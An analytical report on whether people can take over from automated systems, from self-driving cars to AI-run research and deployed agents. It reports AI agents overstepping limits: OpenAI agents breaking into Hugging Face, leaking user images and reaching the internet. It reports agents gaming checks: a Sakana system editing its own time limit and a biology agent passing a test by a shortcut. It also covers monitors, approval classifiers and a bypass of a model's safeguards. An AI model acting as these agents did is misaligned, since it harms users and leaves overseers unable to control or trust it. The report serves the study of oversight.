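Unlike court cases, experiments can vary the operator's role while holding the accident fixed. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who could step in. Either could be a human or a machine.

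In some of the stories, the primary driver was doing the right thing until the secondary driver intervened and caused the crash. Participants blamed the secondary driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. Both were then at fault, and participants blamed the machine less than the human, whether the human had been driving or supervising.

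A human backup who fails to catch a machine's error is this kind of case. The experiment suggests that her presence reduces the blame the machine gets, even if nobody intended this. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and thought that national safety rules might be needed instead.

The backups in those stories had made a mistake, but Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied blame when the backup had little chance of avoiding a crash, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Participants divided responsibility for a crash among the driver, the car and the manufacturer, and judged how able the driver had been to avoid it. They recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still held the driver primarily responsible.

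This is the best direct evidence for Elish's descriptive claim. It also suggests that people don't blame drivers only because they don't know how hard a takeover is, since those who understood the difficulty still blamed the driver. Many people seem to think a driver accepts responsibility by sitting in the seat, regardless of what she can do from there.

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found, across four experiments with 1,045 participants in total, that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human in the same car caused an equivalent one. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) likewise found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for comparable mistakes, even in hard situations.

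These studies do not directly replicate Awad and colleagues' experiment, and the results conflict less than they appear to. Liu and Du compared crashes with a single culprit. People may well judge a machine harshly when it fails alone but less harshly when a human can share the blame. If so, a company with unreliable automation has something to gain from keeping a person in the seat, which gives some reason to ask whether companies do so in order to shift blame.

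All of this research used short written stories. The Benavides jury heard weeks of evidence about how Tesla had designed and sold Autopilot, and it judged the company much more harshly than people reading one of these stories might have.

### Reasons to hold operators responsible

Some operators are negligent. A person who watches television while supervising a test car has done something wrong, and the known weakness of human attention doesn't fully excuse it. Drifting off after half an hour of staring at an empty road is different from starting a programme before the drive begins. Elish's critics can fairly say that her phrase "moral crumple zone" makes it too easy to treat every operator as a victim.

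Accountability may also keep people alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a simulated flight task with an unreliable computer aid. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy missed fewer problems and followed fewer bad recommendations. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, although those who already felt accountable checked the automation more.

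So the threat of blame probably does some good, at least over a short session, but only against failures that effort would prevent. If paying attention cuts an operator's chance of missing a hazard from 50% to 10%, the threat of punishment could make a large difference. If she has one second to respond, attention might cut that chance from 99% to 97%, and punishing her afterwards would do almost nothing to protect the next pedestrian. Nor would it make the company add a second operator or switch the emergency braking back on.

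A third reply is that somebody has to answer for the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) warned of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine that learns does something its makers couldn't predict and its operator couldn't control, so nobody is fairly to blame. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, even though designers and managers are human too.

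I don't think the responsibility gap is a reason to blame someone who could do nothing. Tempe hardly had such a gap, since the NTSB could identify the decisions that removed each layer of protection. The problem there was that criminal law applies far more easily to an individual at the wheel than to a series of reasonable-sounding decisions in an office. In MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), Elish said regulators should ask whether a system's design sets its operators up to fail. The best time to ask is before the system goes into use.

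### Laws that require a human overseer

Many laws are based on the assumption that a human backup can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms, for example to score defendants or decide on benefits. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that human involvement be "meaningful".

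Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad recommendations, and when they do override the algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. The second is that the requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, that official has to explain herself while the agency and its supplier do not.

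He would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

This is a strong argument against assuming that oversight works, but a weaker one against having any oversight. A benefits officer has days to look at a file, whereas Vasquez had seconds, and some officials do catch errors. Green's alternative also depends on institutions, and a committee that approves one algorithm after another could become as inattentive as a tired reviewer.

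The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious law of this kind. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to spot malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
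- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires the organisation using a system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Much of this answers Green. The duty falls first on the provider, and appointing an overseer without authority or training would breach the Act. Pressing a stop button is also much easier than diagnosing a problem. But people who are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it, and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether real overseers catch real errors in the time they have, so a provider could meet the listed requirements on paper with a nominal backup.

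These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

Article 14 also doesn't specify who pays when oversight fails. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more for that question. It covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party was also at fault. If a crash like the one in Tempe happened in the EU and the car was defective, the operator's inattention would not reduce the victim's claim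 against the manufacturer.

### Moving liability away from the driver

Britain has gone further for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. If it runs a red light, the company is responsible. The user-in-charge remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the company hides safety information from the regulator, it commits a crime, and its senior managers may too. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, victims claim from the car's insurer, which can then pursue the manufacturer.

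The protection ends when the car has asked her to take over and the transition period has run out. From then on she is legally the driver, whether or not she has touched the wheel. Her protection therefore depends on how long that period is and on what the car does if she doesn't respond. If one driver in 20 would fail to respond in time, the blame would fall back on people who had done nothing unusual. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested it yet.

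The Act does not count a car as self-driving if it needs a person to monitor it with a view to intervening immediately. This is sensible because it stops a manufacturer from calling a car self-driving while relying on someone to catch its mistakes. But it means that the immunity covers only people who are allowed to look away, so it would not have protected McGee or Vasquez, who had to keep watching. The Act does make it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could make people think it drives itself, which might have helped with a name like Autopilot.

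## Could people take over AI-run research?

In AI-run research, AI agents choose, run and interpret much of the work, sometimes including research on AI itself. People could intervene in three ways, each requiring more understanding than the last: stopping the agents, correcting the work and letting it continue, or doing the research by hand. Correcting research after a mistake mostly means rolling back results and models as well as software.

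### Stopping a training run

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months of computation. The program periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. If it saves one every hour, stopping the run at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average. A stored checkpoint does nothing until someone loads it, so it can sit for a year without harming anyone, unlike a shut-down reactor, which still needs cooling.

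Stopping is also fairly cheap. If a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a needless 12-hour halt wastes $240,000. If only one alarm in 20 is real, halting for 12 hours on every alarm costs $4.8 million for each real problem, which is worth paying if the problem would otherwise have done more harm than that.

The stop has to be out of the agents' reach, though, because agents can get around a limit that they can edit. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, recall an example from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system for automating research. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

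### What automatic restarts can repair

Engineers already leave much of the stopping and restarting to software, because large training runs break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

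*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a newer system that kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips training productively 97% of the time. If the system can't quickly identify the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspect machines and continues training without diagnosing the fault precisely.

These systems repair hardware and software faults, which they detect from symptoms such as a crash or a stalled machine. Mistaken research may produce no such symptoms. If somebody accidentally puts the test questions into the training data, the run can proceed smoothly, and restarting it from a checkpoint will only continue the mistake.

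### OpenAI's response times in 2026

During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, including breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had skilled staff and ran the tests itself, so its response times are some of the best evidence of how quickly people can stop AI-run work.

OpenAI took seven or eight weeks to respond to the first signs of trouble. It saw them in late May but did not escalate them and let the evaluation run, and it later said that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that agents were active for several days in July before staff knew about it. Staff discovered the activity on 20 July and moved to shut it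 down.

Slow detection explains the days in July but not the weeks after May, when staff had already seen something wrong. No one stopped the system despite the warning, as with the ignored emails at Knight Capital.

OpenAI then told its responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles the halt-first policy but allows time to investigate before the pause. Responders now need a reason to let the agents continue, rather than a reason to stop them. The rule also protects responders who might otherwise keep investigating for fear of being blamed for an expensive false alarm. The company also made autonomous shutdown its goal, so that the activity would stop without waiting for a person.

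On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet again. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timings:

| Hours and minutes from the alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0:12 | The agent gets its first question through to an outside chatbot. |
| 0:00 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert. |
| 0:03 | A staff member acknowledges it. |
| After the alert | The training run should stop automatically but doesn't. |
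| About 2:30 | Staff end the run by hand. |

Acknowledging an alert, like putting a hand on the steering wheel, is only the first step in taking over. The acknowledgement took three minutes, but the first effective action took about two and a half hours. If the alert counted as severe and nobody could dismiss it, the 30-minute rule required a pause about two hours before that action.

The timings don't show what caused the delay. Staff may have been trying to understand the alert, waiting for permission, or looking for a way to end the run after the automatic stop failed. Better diagnostic tools would help only with the first. For the others, OpenAI would need to let the person on duty stop a run without asking permission, and give her a control that works even when the automatic stop fails.

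She would not need to know why the agent had misbehaved. OpenAI started shutting down the July activity the day it discovered it, but took much longer to explain it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers didn't intend, to solve hard tasks. It published its main account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, 37 days after the discovery. If staff had needed that explanation before acting, the agents might have run for another five weeks.

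A stop can still come too late, because reloading a saved checkpoint restores only the company's own work and cannot retrieve leaked data. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents in some of the earlier incidents leaked private images from ChatGPT users to the internet.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI also twice halted training more widely. The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks, according to Kahn, and the company announced it on 18 August. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources from its most advanced training to safety.

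After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The pause was to last until staff had confirmed that they had closed the gap in the company's controls and had then done more *red-teaming* (attacking their own system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved.

The visible effects are therefore lost time, diverted staff and an abandoned model. The first pause lasted two weeks, about 4% of a year, and the company could keep its other models running, so the pause was manageable for a firm that sells its products worldwide. It was still much more disruptive than halting one run for half a day. Letting the May evaluation continue probably avoided very little disruption by comparison.

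The first pause also failed to prevent another incident. The agent reached the internet 33 days after OpenAI announced improved controls, and Kahn infers that the improvements were insufficient. A pause gives people time to look for a fault, but they may not find the right one.

### The right number from the wrong method

OpenAI's incidents at least produced alerts. Research can also go wrong silently, when an agent makes a scientific mistake and reports a plausible result.

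Passi and Singh watched this happen in a computational biology laboratory and published their findings in July 2026. (Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh on how overseeing agents wears people down.) The laboratory tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures.

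That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted error and the agent passed the test. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. On another set of flies, the same method could easily have given a wrong result.

A second problem in the same laboratory was even harder to see. One programming language numbers the first frame of a video 0, and another numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label describing the fly's movement is off by one frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph looks normal.

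Passi and Singh conclude that people can oversee agents effectively only under four conditions:

- *Knowledge*: they understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation*: they can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its output.
- *Control*: they can limit its tools and data and forbid some actions.
- *Intervention*: they can pause, redirect or undo its work before errors build up.

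Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. A confirmation button is easier to build than a readable account of what an agent has done, and Passi and Singh found that companies tend to provide the means to intervene, and sometimes to control, but neglect knowledge and observation.

They argue that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. That is true of a subtle error in the fly data, which nobody would think to pause for. The argument is much weaker when an alarm sounds, because a responder can then follow a rule such as OpenAI's without knowing what the agent did, although she will need to know before she restarts it.

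Keeping more records won't necessarily help a person take over. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 29 minutes to read them, which is nearly all the time available to a responder who has half an hour to judge an alert.

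A well-chosen check can save much of that reading. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If both lines rise together, he knows within seconds that something is wrong with the data. But it took a biologist to think of this check, and it would miss a shift of one frame.

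Passi and Singh studied one laboratory and chose the cases to illustrate their argument. Their study shows that an agent can get the right number by an unacceptable method, but not how often agents do so.

### A flaw found six weeks late

The biologists caught the shortcut because they were testing the agent. In ordinary research, other work might have built on the result before anyone checked it.

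Suppose an AI company's agents run 50 experiments a week. In week 1, an agent has to train a small model ten times with a new method and average the scores. It trains the model once, gets a lucky score and copies it ten times. From then on, each new experiment builds on three results from the week before, which the agents choose more or less at random. Call an experiment *tainted* if it contains the flaw or builds on a tainted result. If a share *t* of one week's experiments is tainted, the share in the next week is

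1 − (1 − *t*)³

because an experiment escapes only if all three of its sources are sound.

| Week | New tainted experiments, out of 50 | Total tainted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 of 150 |
| 4 | 21 | 33 of 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 74 of 250 |
| 6 | 50 | 123 of 300 |

At the end of week 6, a researcher notices that the ten scores are identical. Nothing had flagged the failure, so almost six weeks of takeover time have already passed. She can stop the agents in minutes, so no more experiments will be tainted while she thinks.

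Next she has to decide how much to roll back. She could discard everything since the start of week 1. She would only have to know when the trouble began, but she would lose 177 sound experiments along with the 123 tainted ones.

She could instead remove only the tainted ones, if the agents recorded which results they used. A program could then trace the 123 in seconds. Without such records, she would have to read through 300 experiments to work out what influenced what.

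Even with a perfect list, she wouldn't know which conclusions are wrong, because a tainted experiment may have reached the same conclusion it would have reached without the flaw. To find out, somebody has to understand what each experiment took from the earlier ones and whether it mattered. If that takes two hours per experiment, checking all 123 takes 246 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for one person. This is knowledge-based reasoning, because she has no rule for working out how much an inflated score in week 1 affected a design choice in week 4.

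If she dates the start of the trouble too late, it could return after the rollback. Suppose she thinks it began in week 3 and goes back to the end of week 2. Three of the 50 experiments from week 2 are still tainted, and if the agents continue as before, nearly every new experiment will be tainted again within four weeks. Knight Capital's rollback failed for a similar reason.

A mistake's effects are harder to trace once it has influenced a model's training. Suppose the company used the new method in week 4 to train a larger model. It can delete that model and reload an earlier checkpoint. But if the model has already proposed experiments, graded results or written training data for other models, it has influenced work that doesn't cite any affected result. Engineers can't tell from a model's weights which of its behaviors came from a particular mistake.

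The researcher may also want an AI system to help check the 123 experiments. If the company built that system with the tainted method, it could have the same fault it is meant to detect. If the company has kept a model from before week 1, she would do better to use that, even if it is less capable.

### Doing the research by hand

A company that no longer trusted its AI agents would need people to do the agents' work. The best public evidence of how much that would slow research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and interviewed about 15 employees.

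Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If the old pace was 1 and today's is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, or 60% of today's, and progress that now takes a year would take 20 months. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, which would change these figures considerably.

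AI's share of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its researchers more of it as AI sped up their work. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share below 50%. A company that stopped using its AI agents would still have its computers, so on his estimate it would keep at least 75% of today's pace.

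*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives reasons to expect a bigger slowdown. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. A faster company uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. She estimates that AI may now have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten to sustain the doubled pace, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

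Her assumptions let us roughly estimate what would happen without the agents. She treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Cutting labour to a tenth would therefore cut algorithmic progress to about 32% of its current rate, since 1/√10 is 0.32. Progress from larger training runs would continue. Suppose the old pace was 1, with half of it from algorithms, and that algorithms now advance three times as fast, the top of her range. Today's pace is then 2, with 1.5 from algorithms and 0.5 from larger runs. Without the agents, the contribution from algorithms would fall to 0.47 and the total to 0.97. That is slightly slower than before the acceleration began, although the company has the same people.

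| Assumptions | Pace without AI, compared with today's | Time for what is now a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pace 1.3 times the old one, AI's share 80% | 82% | 15 months |
| Pace doubled, AI's share 50% | 75% | 16 months |
| Pace doubled, AI's share 80% | 60% | 20 months |
| Pace tripled, AI's share 80% | 47% | 26 months |
| Cotra's assumptions | 43–49% | 25–28 months |

All of these figures are uncertain. They rest mostly on benchmark scores, and when METR included models from other companies, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Even so, in every row the company still makes progress, at between two fifths and five sixths of its current speed.

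Work that needs a lot of labour and little computing power, such as rolling back tainted results, would slow down far more. If AI multiplies labour by ten, a review that takes a researcher and her agents a week would take her ten weeks without them. Hiring wouldn't make up the difference, because ten people would need to coordinate their work. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

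People could still do the central work. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, so researchers presumably still understand those parts. But the researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's AI leads the company's research by mid-2027. If that happens, new researchers may never do the work that would teach them to take over, as Bainbridge feared for chemical plants.

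People would also have to be willing to take over. METR had to redesign an experiment on programmers' productivity partly because more programmers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some of them. A company has a stronger reason to refuse to give up its AI agents, because its competitors would keep theirs while it worked at half speed. It might accept the slowdown for a few weeks after a serious incident, but probably not for a year.

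### The slack in research

Research still has advantages over flying. A wrong result usually harms nobody until someone acts on it, so researchers may have weeks or months to call in colleagues and sleep on a problem. Unlike a pilot in a stall, they can also repeat an experiment from the beginning with better instruments.

Checking can also work well against a flaw that spreads, because the flaw becomes easier to find as it reaches more experiments. In the earlier example, suppose that every week the company picks five of the 50 new experiments at random and redoes each one, along with every earlier result it rests on. If these audits always expose the flaw when it is present, the company has a 10% chance of finding it in week 1, 33% by the end of week 2, 73% by week 3 and 98% by week 4. At the end of week 3, the company would have 12 tainted experiments instead of 123. If each audit detected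 the flaw only one time in five, the company would still have an even chance of finding it by the end of week 4.

These audits take people a long time. An experiment in week 4 depends on three results from week 3, up to nine from week 2 and up to 27 from week 1. At two hours per result, one audit could take 80 hours, and five would occupy ten people for a week. Agents could do it much faster, which is an advantage over older kinds of automation, since nobody can easily repeat a flight. But agents built on the same model may share blind spots, as the copies of AWS's DNS program did. Using different models would help, as would having people check a few audits themselves.

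The time people have to take over also varies between kinds of research. Researchers can leave a model's weights on a disk for a fortnight, but they can't pause a cell culture for that long. When agents can reach the internet, a mistake may have effects outside the laboratory within minutes. The organisation running the agents then has very little time to stop them, even if it has much longer to work out what went wrong.

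## Could people take over from AI that is already deployed?

A company that halts its own research mostly loses its own time. Deployed AI, which customers or other businesses already use, affects people outside the company, sometimes irreversibly. If people have come to depend on it, switching it off also does harm.

### Switching off an agent that handles orders

Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent that takes orders, charges customers' cards, tells the warehouse what to send and pays suppliers. It handles 2,400 orders a day, around the clock. (All the figures for this company are illustrative.) One afternoon, a clerk notices that it has paid several invoices twice.

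A person can stop an AI agent in seconds, but this will leave some work half done. The number of unfinished actions at any moment is the rate at which the agent starts them multiplied by the time each takes. If the agent handles 100 orders an hour and each takes six minutes, about 10 orders are unfinished. If it also sends suppliers 50 payments a day and each takes two days to clear, 100 payments are still in transit. Those payments will arrive after the agent stops unless someone cancels them at the bank.

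To find actions the agent may have left unfinished, staff need a record that the agent can't edit. The software around the agent can log when each action starts and finishes, so any entry with a start but no finish needs checking. Each payment should also carry a unique reference number, so that the bank rejects a repeat. Without that number, a clerk who can't tell whether a payment went through has to risk either paying twice or not paying at all.

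Some finished actions will be wrong too, and staff need a way to reverse them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, recommends rollback for an agent's other actions as well as its code, so that people don't have to catch every problem beforehand. The wholesaler can refund a customer or cancel a delivery, but it can't unsend an email. It can also delay some actions to give staff time to cancel bad ones, for example by holding every supplier payment for four hours.

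Meanwhile, new orders keep arriving. Suppose four clerks can each process 12 orders an hour for eight hours a day, and a simple program with fixed rules can handle the 80% of orders that come from existing customers for goods in stock.

| Who handles the orders | Orders left for clerks each day | Backlog after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Four clerks | 2,400 | 6,048 |
| The simple program and four clerks | 480 | 288 |
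| The simple program and five clerks | 480 | None |

The simple program does far more to prevent a backlog than another clerk would, but the company still needs clerks for the orders that don't fit the rules. The clerks need their own logins and permission to spend money, and if nobody has processed an order by hand for two years, they will probably process fewer than 12 an hour. A company with no substitute and no trained staff might reasonably leave a faulty agent running, because stopping it would cost more than the duplicate payments.

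### How closely do people read approval prompts?

Many companies try to avoid needing a shutdown by having the agent ask a person before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts.

That number proves little by itself, because if 99 in 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% of commands. Hyrax describes a more informative test, using Anthropic's data. People reviewing an agent's commands caught a dangerous one in only 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. A classifier, an AI system that judges each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline.

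Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A plan explains what the agent intends to do before it starts work, so people probably read it more carefully than a command they're asked to approve after dozens of others. But users may reject some plans only because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever code is inside it. The reports cover only failures, so we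 can't infer from them how often a prompt prevented one.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer for several of its plans, though large business customers still have to turn it on themselves. Anthropic says that this "auto mode" did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business users who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but the difference between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

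### Limits instead of approvals

People can instead set limits in advance and review only the exceptions. If a clerk at the wholesaler spent 30 seconds approving each order, the approvals would take 20 hours a day. If 2% of orders exceeded a limit and she spent five minutes on each, enough time to telephone the customer, she would need four hours a day. A limit also works when nobody is watching. If the bank refuses to let the agent pay out more than £20,000 a day, the company can't lose more than that in a day through the agent's payments, whatever goes wrong.

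Something other than the agent has to enforce limits on its actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding which actions should still go to a person: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how quickly someone must act, how easily someone can check the action, and whether an attacker might be involved. At the wholesaler, the agent could issue a £20 refund on its own. A request to change a supplier's bank details should go to a person, because fraudsters often send such requests and the money is hard to recover. If a stolen card is placing orders every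 few seconds, the agent should block it at once and let a person review the decision later.

Yan's experiment is the best evidence against relying on rules. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and some set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

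People with standing rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions, about 40%. That was 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but setting them up also took time, so the total time saved was uncertain.

The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision open. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against vague rules than against firm limits. Participants couldn't set a spending cap, as a company can, and "spend money" covers purchases of any size.

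People who reviewed every action in Yan's study blocked roughly 60% of the unwanted ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, and the prompts described consequences in plain language. Human approval may work tolerably under those conditions, but they don't hold for an agent that runs hundreds of mostly harmless commands a day.

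Automated review has a different weakness. The reviewer and the agent may share training data, or even be versions of the same model, and so make the same mistakes. Ghanem writes the probability that a flaw gets past both as

average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss the flaws that the agent tends to make. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 times and the reviewer misses 11% of harmful actions in a test. If their errors are independent, 1.1 harmful actions in 10,000 get through. If the reviewer misses half of the agent's own mistakes, 5 in 10,000 do. A test with planted commands can't reveal this difference. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether AI systems that build, defend and test software all fail together.

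A person can supply an independent check only if she forms her own view before seeing the machine's verdict. The wholesaler could have a clerk examine a few randomly chosen actions each day without telling her what the automated reviewer decided. This would take little time and might show whether the limits are set correctly.

### What users fell back on in June 2026

The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 shows what happens when a widely used system disappears without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that on 12 June it received a government order barring foreign nationals from using either model.

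Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Commerce Secretary confirmed the change.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the order gave no specific details and that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The company later trained a new classifier to block the technique.

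When Fable was suspended, most affected programmers switched to another AI model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable on the code-sharing site GitHub. While Fable was available, they named it in 82% of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). During the suspension, they named it in under 1% and named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, in 75%.

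Fable users' work barely suffered during the suspension. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), after adjusting for changes among 8,908 developers who never used it. Fable users opened 4.8 pull requests per day before its release and 5.0 per day during the suspension.

This was an easy test because users had Fable for only three days, too short a time to forget how they had worked before, and Opus scored only about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. The measure of success could also easily have missed a small loss of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers themselves had merged 95% into the project, and over 90% of these users' requests had succeeded even before Fable's release.

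More importantly, almost nobody had to work without AI during the suspension. It is therefore good evidence that one model can replace another for ordinary programming, but hardly any evidence about whether people could take over. If a fault had affected all of Anthropic's models, its customers would have had to use another company's model or their own staff.

The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed when Fable went offline, while new requests fell back to another model. The research firm Gartner advised companies to choose a substitute according to the risk of each task, rather than accept the automatic replacement for everything, and to pause work that couldn't tolerate lower quality. For the wholesaler, that might mean letting an older model answer customers' questions but not pay suppliers.

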